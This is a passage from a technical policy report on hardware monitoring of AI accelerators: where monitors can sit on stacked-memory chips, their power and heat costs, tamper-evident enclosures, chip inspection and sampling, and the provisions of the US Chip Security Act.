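Direct stacking greatly reduces the energy needed to move a bit, but not the energy needed to hash it. The hashing estimates used earlier for HBM were 3.1 picojoules per bit for an old Bitcoin mining chip and 0.31 for an assumed circuit ten times as efficient. An HBM access uses about 3.8 picojoules per bit, so the efficient circuit would add 8% to the energy of moving the data. On the Chinese test chip, it would add 35–47%.

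Raptor, an accelerator from d-Matrix, is a more extreme case, with a processor on top of a single DRAM die, and it moves 100 TB/s. d-Matrix measured 0.37 picojoules per bit for the vertical connections on working silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on the company. At full speed, these connections use 296 of the package's 422 watts.

| | Chinese test chip (16 TB/s) | Raptor (100 TB/s) |
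|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 84–113 W | 296 W |
| Hashing all of it at 0.31 picojoules per bit (assumed) | 40 W | 248 W |
| Hashing all of it at 3.1 picojoules per bit (mining chip) | 397 W | 2,480 W |
| Hashing a 1% sample at 0.31 picojoules per bit | 0.4 W | 2.5 W |

The two figures for moving data are not quite comparable, because the test chip's figure covers the whole memory access and Raptor's covers only the connections. Still, even an efficient hashing circuit would use almost as much power on Raptor as the connections do. A circuit with the mining chip's efficiency would use more power than either accelerator uses in total.

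A monitor that hashed everything would therefore use much of the power and cooling that the designers hoped to gain from stacking. Sampling and occasional snapshots both avoid this. Snapshots are also faster on these chips because they have so much bandwidth relative to their capacity. Reading a full HBM4 stack takes 13 milliseconds, while the test chip could read its 80 GB in 5 milliseconds and Raptor could read its 32 GB in about a third of a millisecond.

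The hashing circuits would have to keep up with the memory unless the processor waited while they worked more slowly. At a tenth of Raptor's full memory speed, a snapshot would take 3.2 milliseconds, and the efficient circuit would draw about 25 watts while taking it. Hourly snapshots would add almost nothing to average power.

### The heat from a one-watt monitor

A circuit that only counts would use much less power. The effect of one watt depends mostly on how far its heat can spread. Simple formulas give rough estimates for two cases, though neither is a simulation of a real chip.

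In the first case, the monitor consists of many small circuits spread evenly over the processor. Li and colleagues assume a liquid-cooled copper plate that removes 10,000 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, on a chip of 800 mm². One watt then adds

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{hA} = \frac{1}{10{,}000 \times 0.0008} \approx 0.13\ \text{degrees}$$

where $P$ is the monitor's power, $h$ is the cooling plate's performance and $A$ is the chip's area. This leaves out the resistance of the DRAM between the processor and the plate. imec's model includes it, and if its coolant was at 30°C (an assumption), its stack warmed by about 0.27 degrees per watt before any remedies. The estimate for a spread-out monitor is therefore between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees.

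In the second case, the whole watt comes from one square millimetre. The heat has to spread sideways through the silicon before the cooler can remove it, and this adds a local rise of roughly

$$\Delta T_{\text{local}} \approx \frac{P}{4kr} = \frac{1}{4 \times 110 \times 0.00056} \approx 4\ \text{degrees}$$

Here $k$ is the thermal conductivity of warm silicon, about 110 watts per metre per degree, and $r$ is the radius in metres of a circle with an area of one square millimetre. The formula assumes a thick block of silicon. The hot spot would probably be worse in a thin die with insulating layers above and below it. Spreading the circuit over 10 mm² would reduce the local temperature rise to about 1.3 degrees, and a meter that needed only 0.1 watts would cause a tenth of the rise at either size.

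The concentrated monitor would produce 1 W/mm², compared with an average of 0.3 for the test chip and about 0.5 for Raptor. In simulations by He and colleagues, the centre of the processor became hottest. The difference between hot spots reached 11.1 degrees in a 3D stack, compared with 2.5 degrees in a flat chip. A designer should therefore put the monitor near the edge if the signals it needs can reach it there.

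Whether a chip can run even a fraction of a degree hotter depends on how close it already is to its temperature limit. Many of the high-bandwidth designs that Mo and colleagues examined exceeded 85°C. Li and colleagues simulated one variant that reached 84.9°C after they cut its computing capacity by 30%. A one-watt monitor spread across the chip would push that variant over the limit, so its designers would have to slow it down slightly.

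However, the limit is not absolute. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so they must be refreshed more often, which leaves less time for useful work. Wang and colleagues estimate that heating their design from 65 to 105°C would reduce its usable bandwidth by about 10%. d-Matrix designed Raptor's DRAM to work at 105°C, where it needs refreshing eight times as often as usual. The company made the memory banks unusually small, which kept the bandwidth lost to a full refresh to 1.37%. A meter that warmed such a chip by a few tenths of a degree would make little difference.

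### On the processor die

Without a base die, the memory controllers move back to the processor, which becomes the most convenient place for a meter. Each controller could have a counter for reads and writes, and a root of trust could add up the counts and sign the total. Even 256 eight-byte counters would produce only 2 KB per reading, before the chip reduced them to a single record. A meter on the processor could also count arithmetic operations directly, including those on data that never leaves the chip.

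Memory traffic alone would be a somewhat better guide to computation on the Chinese test chip than on a large GPU. When Rubin generates text for a single user, its memory limits it to about 0.2% of its peak arithmetic rate. The test chip has more bandwidth relative to its computing power, so it could reach about 6% of its peak on the same kind of work at 16-bit precision. A verifier who knew only the traffic would still be uncertain about the number of operations, but by a smaller factor.

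Checking content might also become easier, because software in these designs places each core's share of the data in the memory directly above it, rather than scattering each row of a matrix across all the memory stacks. A checking circuit beside the core could read a calculation's inputs and results from that memory, though it would need data from other cores when the cores combine their partial results.

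The checks would have to cover every core. One core of the test chip has 5 GB of memory, enough for a model with five billion parameters at one byte each. If the GPU's designer left a single core unmonitored, the measured traffic total would be only about 6% too low, but someone could secretly run a small model on that core.

The big disadvantage is that one company would again design both the processor and the monitor. The DRAM maker could still provide a second measurement by counting read commands inside the memory dies, as in a custom HBM stack, but it may not be independent either. d-Matrix designed Raptor's DRAM die together with its processor, including the arrangement of spare memory banks, and has not said who manufactures it.

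### In an added layer

A separate monitoring die between the memory and the processor would put back a layer that designers removed. The temperature increase from its position alone should be tolerable. When imec removed the base die, the temperature fell by less than 4 degrees, so adding a die of similar thickness and material would probably raise it by about the same amount, plus whatever the die's own circuits add. The die could also preserve most of the bandwidth if it passed every signal straight through rather than funneling them into a few fast lines.

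Such a layer could act as a tap or an interlock. A tap would copy signals as they passed. A tap used for metering would need only the command lines, while one that checked content could copy the data from a few randomly chosen channels at a time. An interlock would need a switch on every channel and could cut off the memory if a licence expired, but any delay it added would slow every access.

The memory and the processor already come from different kinds of factory, and the manufacturer joins them afterwards. A third party could therefore make the monitoring layer, as in the earlier research on security dies. The processor could bypass this layer only by keeping its data in on-die memory. The test chip has 64 MB of on-die memory, a third as much as AMD's MI455X.

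An independent maker would still need a lot of help from the processor's designer. Direct stacking has no standard interface like HBM's, which would have let one chiplet design fit accelerators from several companies. Raptor's vertical interface has no PHY and none of the usual signalling conventions, and ServeTheHome reports that Samsung considers a single design process for memory and processor essential for zHBM. Each accelerator would probably need its own monitoring layer, with connections placed exactly to match it.

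Manufacturing is another difficulty. zHBM depends on bonding whole wafers together before cutting them into chips, so the manufacturer can't pick out the good dies first. A defect in the monitoring layer could ruin a good processor and all the memory above it. A layer with few circuits would be less likely to have such a defect, as is true of a sparsely filled active interposer.

Height limits the addition of a die to today's HBM stacks more than it would for memory stacked directly on the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on SK hynix explains that an HBM stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall because it has to match the thickness of the processor beside it. Manufacturers already thin the DRAM dies to about 50 micrometres to fit sixteen of them. An extra die of that thickness would replace one DRAM layer in a 48 GB stack, removing 3 GB. Memory on top of the processor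 doesn't have to match the height of a chip beside it, so heat and yield would probably be the tighter limits.

### At the edge of the package

A monitor at the package edge would be the easiest to make independently. In the design by Wang and colleagues, several stacks sit side by side on an interposer and exchange data through links on all four edges, at up to 1 TB/s per stack. A separate chiplet on those links could examine everything that enters or leaves a stack without having to fit between the memory and the processor.

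It would also have much less data to handle. Li and colleagues assume 900 GB/s between accelerators, an eighteenth of the test chip's memory traffic. Hashing all the data sent between accelerators would take about 2 watts with the efficient circuit, or about 22 watts at the mining chip's efficiency, and the heat would be released away from the hottest part of the stack.

But stacking makes it harder to judge what a chip is doing from its edge. Rubin's links to other GPUs carry about a sixth as much data as its memory does. On the test chip, the links carry only about an eighteenth as much, so a monitor at the edge would miss a larger share of the traffic. If a package held four GPUs, as imec proposes, a monitor at the package's outer edge would also miss the traffic between them. It could identify training that spans many packages, as a monitor at the network card can, but not a job that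 fits inside one.

| Place | Metering | Content checking | Independence from the processor's designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Arithmetic and memory traffic | Samples and snapshots | None |
| Added layer | Memory traffic | Samples and snapshots | Partial, since the layer has to match each processor |
| Package edge | External traffic only | All external traffic, but nothing in memory | Good |

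The processor die is the best of the three locations for metering because only there can a monitor count arithmetic, and the added overhead is small. A second count from the DRAM dies would make the arithmetic count harder to falsify. For content checking, the added layer offers the best combination of access to data and independence from the processor's designer, but nobody has designed a layer for this purpose. Until somebody does, a verifier who distrusts the designer would have to rely on monitoring at the package edge, where most of the relevant data never appear.

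### Which products are coming

Large data center GPUs, including AMD's MI455X and Nvidia's Rubin, still have their HBM beside the processor. TrendForce reports that the later Rubin Ultra will use HBM4E.

Nvidia plans a bigger change for Feynman, which TrendForce expects in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* reports that Feynman will use stacked GPU dies and custom HBM, but the roadmap does not specify whether the memory will go on top of those dies.

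| Product | What is stacked | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | Compute dies on cache dies, HBM at the side | 2026 product |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 at the side | In production |
| Nvidia Feynman | GPU dies, with custom HBM | Planned for 2028 |
| d-Matrix Raptor | Processor on one DRAM die | Planned for 2027 |
| Chinese test chip | Four DRAM dies on a processor | Built and measured |
| Samsung zHBM | HBM on an accelerator | Concept, no production date |

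It is uncertain whether Feynman will have a conventional base die. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* explains that custom HBM lets a company design the logic that controls the memory and build it into its own processor. That would take functions away from the base die even if the memory stayed beside the processor. Nvidia's newer NVHBM instead puts the memory controller in the base die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* notes that Nvidia is offering it only to partners who design their own chips and that it won't be in the Rubin systems now in production. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, reports that Amazon, the only named customer, has not said which chip will use it.

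AMD is also researching more complex 3D stacking, according to heise online, but it has not announced an accelerator with DRAM on top of the processor.

Raptor is the closest to market of the designs that join memory and processor directly. d-Matrix's chief executive said in June that it would launch in 2027, though the company gave no firm date at Hot Chips. Raptor avoids much of imec's heat problem by putting the processor on top, directly under the cooler, with only one layer of DRAM beneath it. imec is now studying GPUs on top of HBM as well. Raptor's design sacrifices capacity, with 32 GB per card compared with 288 GB on a Rubin GPU.

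In China, a collaboration that includes Peking University, the memory company Xi'an UniIC and the chip company Houmo AI has built a test chip but has not announced a large data center product. Li and colleagues describe the chip's memory technology as commercially deployed. Their simulations suggest that the design, with a processor made on a 7-nanometre process, could generate text about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, which uses a newer 4-nanometre process. Direct stacking could therefore help Chinese companies get high memory bandwidth without the HBM that the United States restricts, and a rule about HBM base dies would not affect these chips.

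Raptor and the test chip are built for inference and are much less suited to very large training runs. 40,000 of the test chips would need almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations at their peak 16-bit rate, compared with about 40 hours for the same number of Rubin GPUs at 8-bit precision. If the aim is to limit the largest training runs, monitors in HBM base dies could cover most of the relevant hardware for several more years. zHBM needs hybrid bonding, which Counterpoint Research expects to enter full-scale HBM production around 2029 or 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. A rule meant to cover inference as well would have gaps as soon as chips like Raptor went on sale, unless it required the measurement itself and let each manufacturer choose which die makes it.

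## Tamper-evident enclosures, cooling and inspection

Whichever die makes the measurement, the accelerator will spend years in a building its owner controls. The owner could open the accelerator and alter the monitor or its wiring, so designers want an enclosure that reveals any intrusion. Banks have long protected encryption keys this way, but in small devices that give off little heat. An accelerator gives off more than a kilowatt of heat, needs fast links to other machines, and sometimes fails and has to be replaced.

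### Ways to detect an intrusion

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that guards secret keys and erases them when it detects an attack. Manufacturers usually wrap it in a fragile foil covered with conductive traces, which is very hard to remove intact. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) describe the IBM 4758, a module from around 2000 that checks its foil for broken traces, short circuits and changes in conductivity. They write that the technique has changed little since. Finer traces detect smaller holes but are harder to manufacture. Their own design spins a coarse mesh around the computer at high speed, which makes the mesh harder to attack.

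A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns the random irregularities of a manufactured object into a secret key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains how a device can measure tiny differences in capacitance across its enclosure's mesh, derive a key from them and use that key to decrypt its other secrets. Damage to the mesh changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if the attack happened while the power was off. The enclosure therefore needs no battery.

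Temperature also changes the capacitances, so the device has to correct small errors. Too much correction could hide a small intrusion, and too little would lock out an honest owner. The right amount is harder to find for accelerators because they get hot. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so a running device would also need sensors that respond within milliseconds. Many chips already contain a PUF made from memory cells, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that this kind of PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

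Radio can monitor a larger space. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed antennas in a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled inside it. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the measurement. They tested this with a robot that pushed metal needles through holes in the lid of a running server. Over ten days, despite moving fans and changing temperatures, the system reliably detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm. In an empty box, it detected needles 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm.

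A few antennas can cover a whole server, although some regions may get too little signal. Technicians can open the case for repairs and record a new reference measurement afterward, whereas nobody can reseal a mesh. For compute governance, the verifier would have to control the recording of new reference measurements. Otherwise, an owner could tamper with the server and record the altered state as normal.

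Seals are simpler, but they raise no alarm, so someone has to examine them. Götte and Scheuermann describe seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material. Some contain random scratches in metal, and others contain randomly cut optical fibres. Inspectors record a seal's pattern when they attach it and later check the seal against that record in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were reportedly defeated, but they think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

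Cameras can show who approached the machines between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors install their own cameras and aim them at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies one. Both sides would also monitor the entrances used for equipment, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the START arms treaty. According to the report, monitoring the entrances should be feasible within two years.

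### The best existing enclosures

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. Level 4 requires "a complete envelope of protection" that detects and responds to every unauthorised attempt at physical access. The module must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. *SpaceTEE* (2017) found that only 13 of 332 listed modules met the level 4 requirements for physical security. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines.

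Nobody has publicly broken those four, although someone did break an older IBM module. That is only moderately reassuring, because manufacturers keep their protections secret and outside researchers have published little about them.

Hardware security modules are much easier to cool than GPUs. IBM's 4767, which is certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4, is a PCIe card, and a PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. TweakTown's *Frore Systems intros LiquidJet coldplates that cool 1400W NVIDIA GB300 AI GPUs* gives 1,400 watts for its successor, and Rubin reportedly reaches 2,300. A GPU enclosure therefore has to let out 16 to 30 times as much heat as a slot-powered card can produce. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested existing anti-tamper methods extensively on chips of this kind.

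### Getting heat through the barrier

The smallest possible enclosure would wrap the package itself. The barrier would then lie between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows, and all the heat would have to cross it. The temperature difference across such a barrier is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,L}{k\,A}$$

where $P$ is the power, $L$ the barrier's thickness, $k$ its thermal conductivity and $A$ its area. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculated that 2 cm of copper over a 700-watt die of 820 mm² would add 42 degrees.

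The next table repeats the calculation for a 2,300-watt GPU, assuming that its heat leaves through 1,600 mm² of silicon without spreading sideways.

| Barrier | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, 20 mm | 401 | 72 degrees |
| Copper, 1 mm | 401 | 3.6 degrees |
| Silicon, 0.1 mm | 110 | 1.3 degrees |
| Plastic film, 0.1 mm | 0.2 (typical) | 720 degrees |

The temperature drop across the copper block alone would exceed the 50-degree allowance assumed earlier for the whole path from silicon to coolant. A plastic film would be far worse, so an ordinary foil mesh can't go between a GPU and its cold plate. A plain metal sheet would conduct heat well enough but couldn't detect tampering. The barrier would need sensing wires inside a material such as silicon or ceramic, and each joint between layers would add some thermal resistance.

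If the enclosure also contains the cold plate, only the coolant has to cross the boundary. Removing 2,300 watts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 3.3 litres a minute. At 2 metres per second, that flow fits through a pipe 6 mm wide, and a second pipe carries the water out. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 20 degrees and moves at 10 metres per second would need an opening of almost 100 cm², more than 300 times the area of the pipe.

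Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to protect such openings. Air could pass through metallised foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and radio sensing would detect changes to the foam's shape. Liquid could pass through a similar barrier, or the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a separate loop at the boundary. With the closed loop, no liquid would cross the boundary, but the heat exchanger would add a temperature difference, and a pump inside the enclosure would be hard to repair.

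In imec's simulation of memory on top of a GPU, cooling the package from both sides lowered the temperature by 17 degrees. But two-sided cooling makes a package-level enclosure harder to build, because heat would have to cross the enclosure on both faces. The lower face also carries the power and data connections, and each connection needs a gap in the enclosure's mesh or a place within it. It would be easier to put both cold plates inside a larger enclosure.

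### Package, board, tray or rack

A larger enclosure needs less adaptation to a particular chip, so engineers could probably design and deploy it sooner. But it makes repairs harder, because anyone who opens it to replace one part can access everything else inside.

If 5% of GPUs fail each year (an illustrative rate), an enclosure with one GPU has a 5% chance of a failure within a year. The chance rises to 19% with four GPUs and almost 98% with 72. A 72-GPU rack sealed for three years would lose about ten GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. Spares suit Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the GPUs, better than Google's, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

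Breaching a bigger enclosure also gives an attacker more GPUs. Someone who wanted 10,000 unmonitored GPUs would have to breach 10,000 single-GPU enclosures, 2,500 trays of four, or 139 racks.

| Boundary | Cooling | Repair | GPUs exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | All heat crosses a thin barrier | Replace the package | 1 |
| Board | Coolant pipes cross the boundary | Replace the board | 1 or a few |
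| Tray | Coolant pipes cross the boundary | Replace or reseal the tray | 4 |
| Rack | Large pipes cross the boundary | Rely on spares or open the rack | 72 |

Enclosing the whole tray looks like the best compromise for liquid-cooled machines. Tom's Hardware's *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) describes a single water block that cools two Blackwell GPUs and a CPU. A tray enclosure could contain the whole block, while an enclosure for each package would have to fit underneath it. A tray enclosure would also contain the network card, which is necessary if the card hosts a monitor. Traffic between trays would still need encryption because it would cross unprotected cables.

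Petrie and Aarne recommend using both a chip-level barrier and a larger enclosure around it, so that an intruder who got through the outer enclosure would still have little room to work on the chip.

### Whether burial protects a monitor

Stacking might seem to enclose a monitor without extra hardware. A monitor in an HBM base die sits above the interposer and can have a dozen or more DRAM dies on top of it, so to alter it an owner would have to take apart a delicate stack and put it back together in working order. O'Gara and colleagues agree that small features and advanced packaging make it harder for attackers to find and reach a particular circuit.

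A buried die can detect an intrusion and erase its keys only if designers add sensors and circuits for this. Burial also does not prevent attacks that exploit faulty firmware or interfere with the die through its power supply. An owner might also replace the whole stack with one that has no monitor, unless the manufacturer has paired the original stack with the processor.

The same layers also block inspectors, who need to confirm that the monitor is present, matches its published design and connects to the right wires. O'Gara and colleagues warn that complex packages make hidden malicious circuits harder to find.

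An owner who wants to cheat, however, must alter many chips and keep them all working, whereas inspectors can take a small sample and destroy it. Burying the monitor inside the stack therefore helps the verifier overall if the agreement allows destructive inspection, but otherwise it may protect a fake monitor as well as a real one.

### What imaging can resolve

X-rays pass through an entire package without damaging it. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows three-dimensional scans of an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older GPU with its HBM on a silicon interposer. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the scans show the die, interposer, solder bumps and vertical vias, but do not adequately resolve the fine wiring inside the interposer.

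Yahyaei and colleagues recommend that a feature be two to three times as large as the resolution for an inspector to interpret it reliably. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the feature would be 1.4 to 2.1 micrometres wide. A square of that width covers 8 to 18 logic gates, using the earlier estimate of a quarter of a square micrometre per gate. A scan could therefore reveal a missing die or a large extra one, but could not confirm the monitor's circuit.

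Newer packages are harder to inspect because their connections are closer together. Yahyaei and colleagues suggest spacing bumps about 25 micrometres apart so that they appear clearly on an example system with 0.5-micrometre resolution, but TSMC's hybrid bonding spaces its connections 6 micrometres apart. Factory scans of every package would show even less detail, because large packages can't sit close to the X-ray source. A simulated production-line setup had a resolution of only about 7 micrometres.

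Infrared light can show finer detail because silicon is transparent to it. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes photographing a chip's circuits through its back, which many common packages leave exposed. But *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) notes that this requires wavelengths of 1 to 3 micrometres, at which modern features are at the limit of what even special lenses can resolve. In a stack, the wiring of the outer dies also hides the dies behind them.

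A monitor is easiest to inspect before it is packaged. Inspectors could photograph the bare die at the packaging plant and then watch the assembly. This would be easier to arrange if the monitor were manufactured separately, as in the interposer research.

Some malicious changes would escape nearly any imaging. The IRIS paper cites a demonstration of changes that alter only the doping of transistors, the traces of other elements that control how the silicon conducts. These changes would not show up under infrared light, electron microscopes or ptychography, an X-ray technique with much finer resolution. The paper's remedy is to design the circuit so that a useful malicious change would have to be large enough to see.

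### Taking a sample apart

Full inspection destroys the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how the laboratory removes the package, then strips away the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each. This is slow and expensive, so only a sample of chips can be inspected this way.

Petrie and Aarne, who proposed scanning randomly chosen chips, do not give a sample size or a procedure. One possible procedure has five steps:

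1. The owner declares the serial number and location of every accelerator.
2. Both sides contribute to a random draw, so that neither can steer it.
3. The owner erases any confidential data, and inspectors seal the chosen accelerators and take them to a laboratory that both sides trust.
4. The laboratory X-rays each package to count and measure its dies.
5. It then takes the stack apart, photographs the monitor layer by layer and compares the images with the design.

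The earlier formula for random checks applies if it also includes the probability $d$ that the laboratory recognises an altered chip. With a fraction $p$ of the chips altered, a sample of $n$ finds at least one with probability

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

If the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines, a 95% chance of detection requires a sample of 29 chips when one in ten is altered, about 300 when one in a hundred is, and about 3,000 when one in a thousand is. In a data center with 40,000 GPUs, a sample of 300 means destroying 0.75% of them. If the laboratory recognised only half of the altered chips it examined, that sample would have to be about 600. If $d$, the probability of recognising an altered chip, is zero, as it might be for changes in doping, inspection cannot detect the alteration at any sample size.

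Sampling works best against a dishonest manufacturer. A change to the masks that print the circuit would appear on every chip made with them, so a few good inspections could reveal it. Sampling would be much less likely to catch an owner who altered 40 chips out of 40,000, so enclosures, seals and cameras have to cover that case. Because owners can alter chips after delivery, the sample should include chips in use as well as new ones from the factory.

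### Evidence of tampering and self-disabling hardware

Evidence of tampering is enough to deter an owner who fears being caught, and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary inspection. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any that stop sending it. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that a first version could be in use within one to three years.

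An owner who doesn't care about being detected could soon break into even a strong box. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture for the estimate that the best safes would withstand an expert for only several minutes. The hardware would have to disable itself before the intruder could reach the circuit that triggers this.

Erasing the signing key would stop the chip from making credible reports, but the chip could still compute. A PUF could also stop it from computing if the accelerator's firmware were encrypted with the enclosure's key. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single leaked copy of the firmware could then unlock many chips.

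Permanently damaging the chip is more reliable. Antifuses are tiny elements that change state once and then block essential circuits. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them through the processor, but this requires a new chip design. A capacitor that sends a destructive voltage into the chip would be easier to add to an existing design. A thin reactive layer could destroy the chip with heat, but Petrie and colleagues caution that it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

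All of these methods need energy at the moment of the attack, and the sensors must work even when the accelerator is unplugged. Staat and colleagues argue that the system must treat any loss of power as a breach, because someone could have altered the sensors while the power was off. Under that rule, a flat battery could destroy a working GPU. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) suggests supplying power during shipment, as is done for refrigerated food.

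False alarms become very expensive at this point. If each of 40,000 GPUs had its own enclosure with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the owner would lose 400 GPUs a year, more than one a day. Keeping losses to one a month would require an annual rate of 0.03%. The ten-day radio test on one server gives little evidence about such rare events, since 10,000 trays would together log ten days of operation in under 90 seconds.

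Adding sensors does not necessarily solve this. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting each of several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by silencing one. But ten sensors, each with a 0.1% annual false-alarm rate, would together have a rate of about 1%. Requiring two sensors to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if their errors were independent, but an intruder would then only have to evade all but one of the sensors. A compromise would be to erase the keys after one alarm and destroy the chip only after two.

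Self-disabling hardware also creates a new target for sabotage. An enemy who could trigger the self-disabling mechanism remotely might destroy all of a data center's accelerators at once. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody be able to trigger it maliciously at scale.

### Against a state

A state can buy many accelerators to practise on, hire specialists and spend years on the problem. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but they couldn't estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. A high cost would hinder an evader who needs thousands of chips, but would barely hinder a thief who wants one valuable model. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI accelerators may be in service for only about three years, so manufacturers can fix known weaknesses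 in the next generation before attackers have used them widely.

Physical custody of the chips reduces dependence on any one enclosure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering chips in monitored facilities and switching off any whose use inspectors can't verify. As a last resort, they would have operators cut power to the whole site, which they expect to work even if the chips' own controls fail.

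The assessment covers only technical feasibility and leaves out questions of sovereignty. A government that expelled the inspectors could turn the power back on, and only chips that had disabled themselves would stay off.

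## What the US Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of advanced AI chips after shipping them abroad. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it as part of the annual defence bill. The Act is meant to catch smuggling, so it deals with where a chip is, not what it computes. Companies could probably comply without adding any of the monitors or enclosures that researchers have proposed.

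### From a stand-alone bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. The original House text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By late August, a revised text on the House Rules Committee's site (2025) allowed a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

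Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga offered the text as an amendment in June. Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the defence bill the House passed had no comparable provisions. But The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version included the act, along with two other bills on China and chips. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

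On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include all three bills in the final package. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed very little, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to vote on it.

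### Chips, deadlines and duties

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers data center products under export-control codes 3A090 and 4A090, which apply to advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and under a few related codes. It excludes CPUs, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything inside the United States, so a company would have no new duties for chips it used to train its largest models in Texas. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to regulate companies that only manufacture chips for others, so TSMC would not have to add anything to the interposers or base dies it makes.

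Every covered product that a company exports, or moves within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days after the act becomes law | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
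| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules |
| 1 year | Final rules and the basic requirement |
| 2 years, then annually for three more years | Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms |
| Within 2 years of each assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

If the act became law at the end of 2026, exporters would have to meet the basic requirement by the end of 2027. The first stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

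The requirement has weakened during negotiations. The committee's March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires it only to the extent that Commerce recommends in its own report to Congress, so Commerce could limit what it has to require by recommending very little. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, but it would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand.

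The duty to report diversion has softened too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 version, which required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the June text, the final rule "may" contain a reporting duty. If Commerce included one, it could be stricter than the original. A company would have to notify the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This would apply even without evidence of smuggling.

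Commerce could also keep a record of every covered product abroad, including its location and current user, and require companies throughout the supply chain to provide the information. This record may matter as much as the mechanism, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't reveal missing chips without such a list. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so companies would face legal penalties as well as the loss of Nvidia's goodwill.

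### Inspections, attestations and pings

The June text names three kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce approve others. Commerce could require different ones for different regions or companies.

The first is a periodic inspection or inventory where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Visits should therefore be random or at very short notice. Commerce could require this under the text but would not have to.

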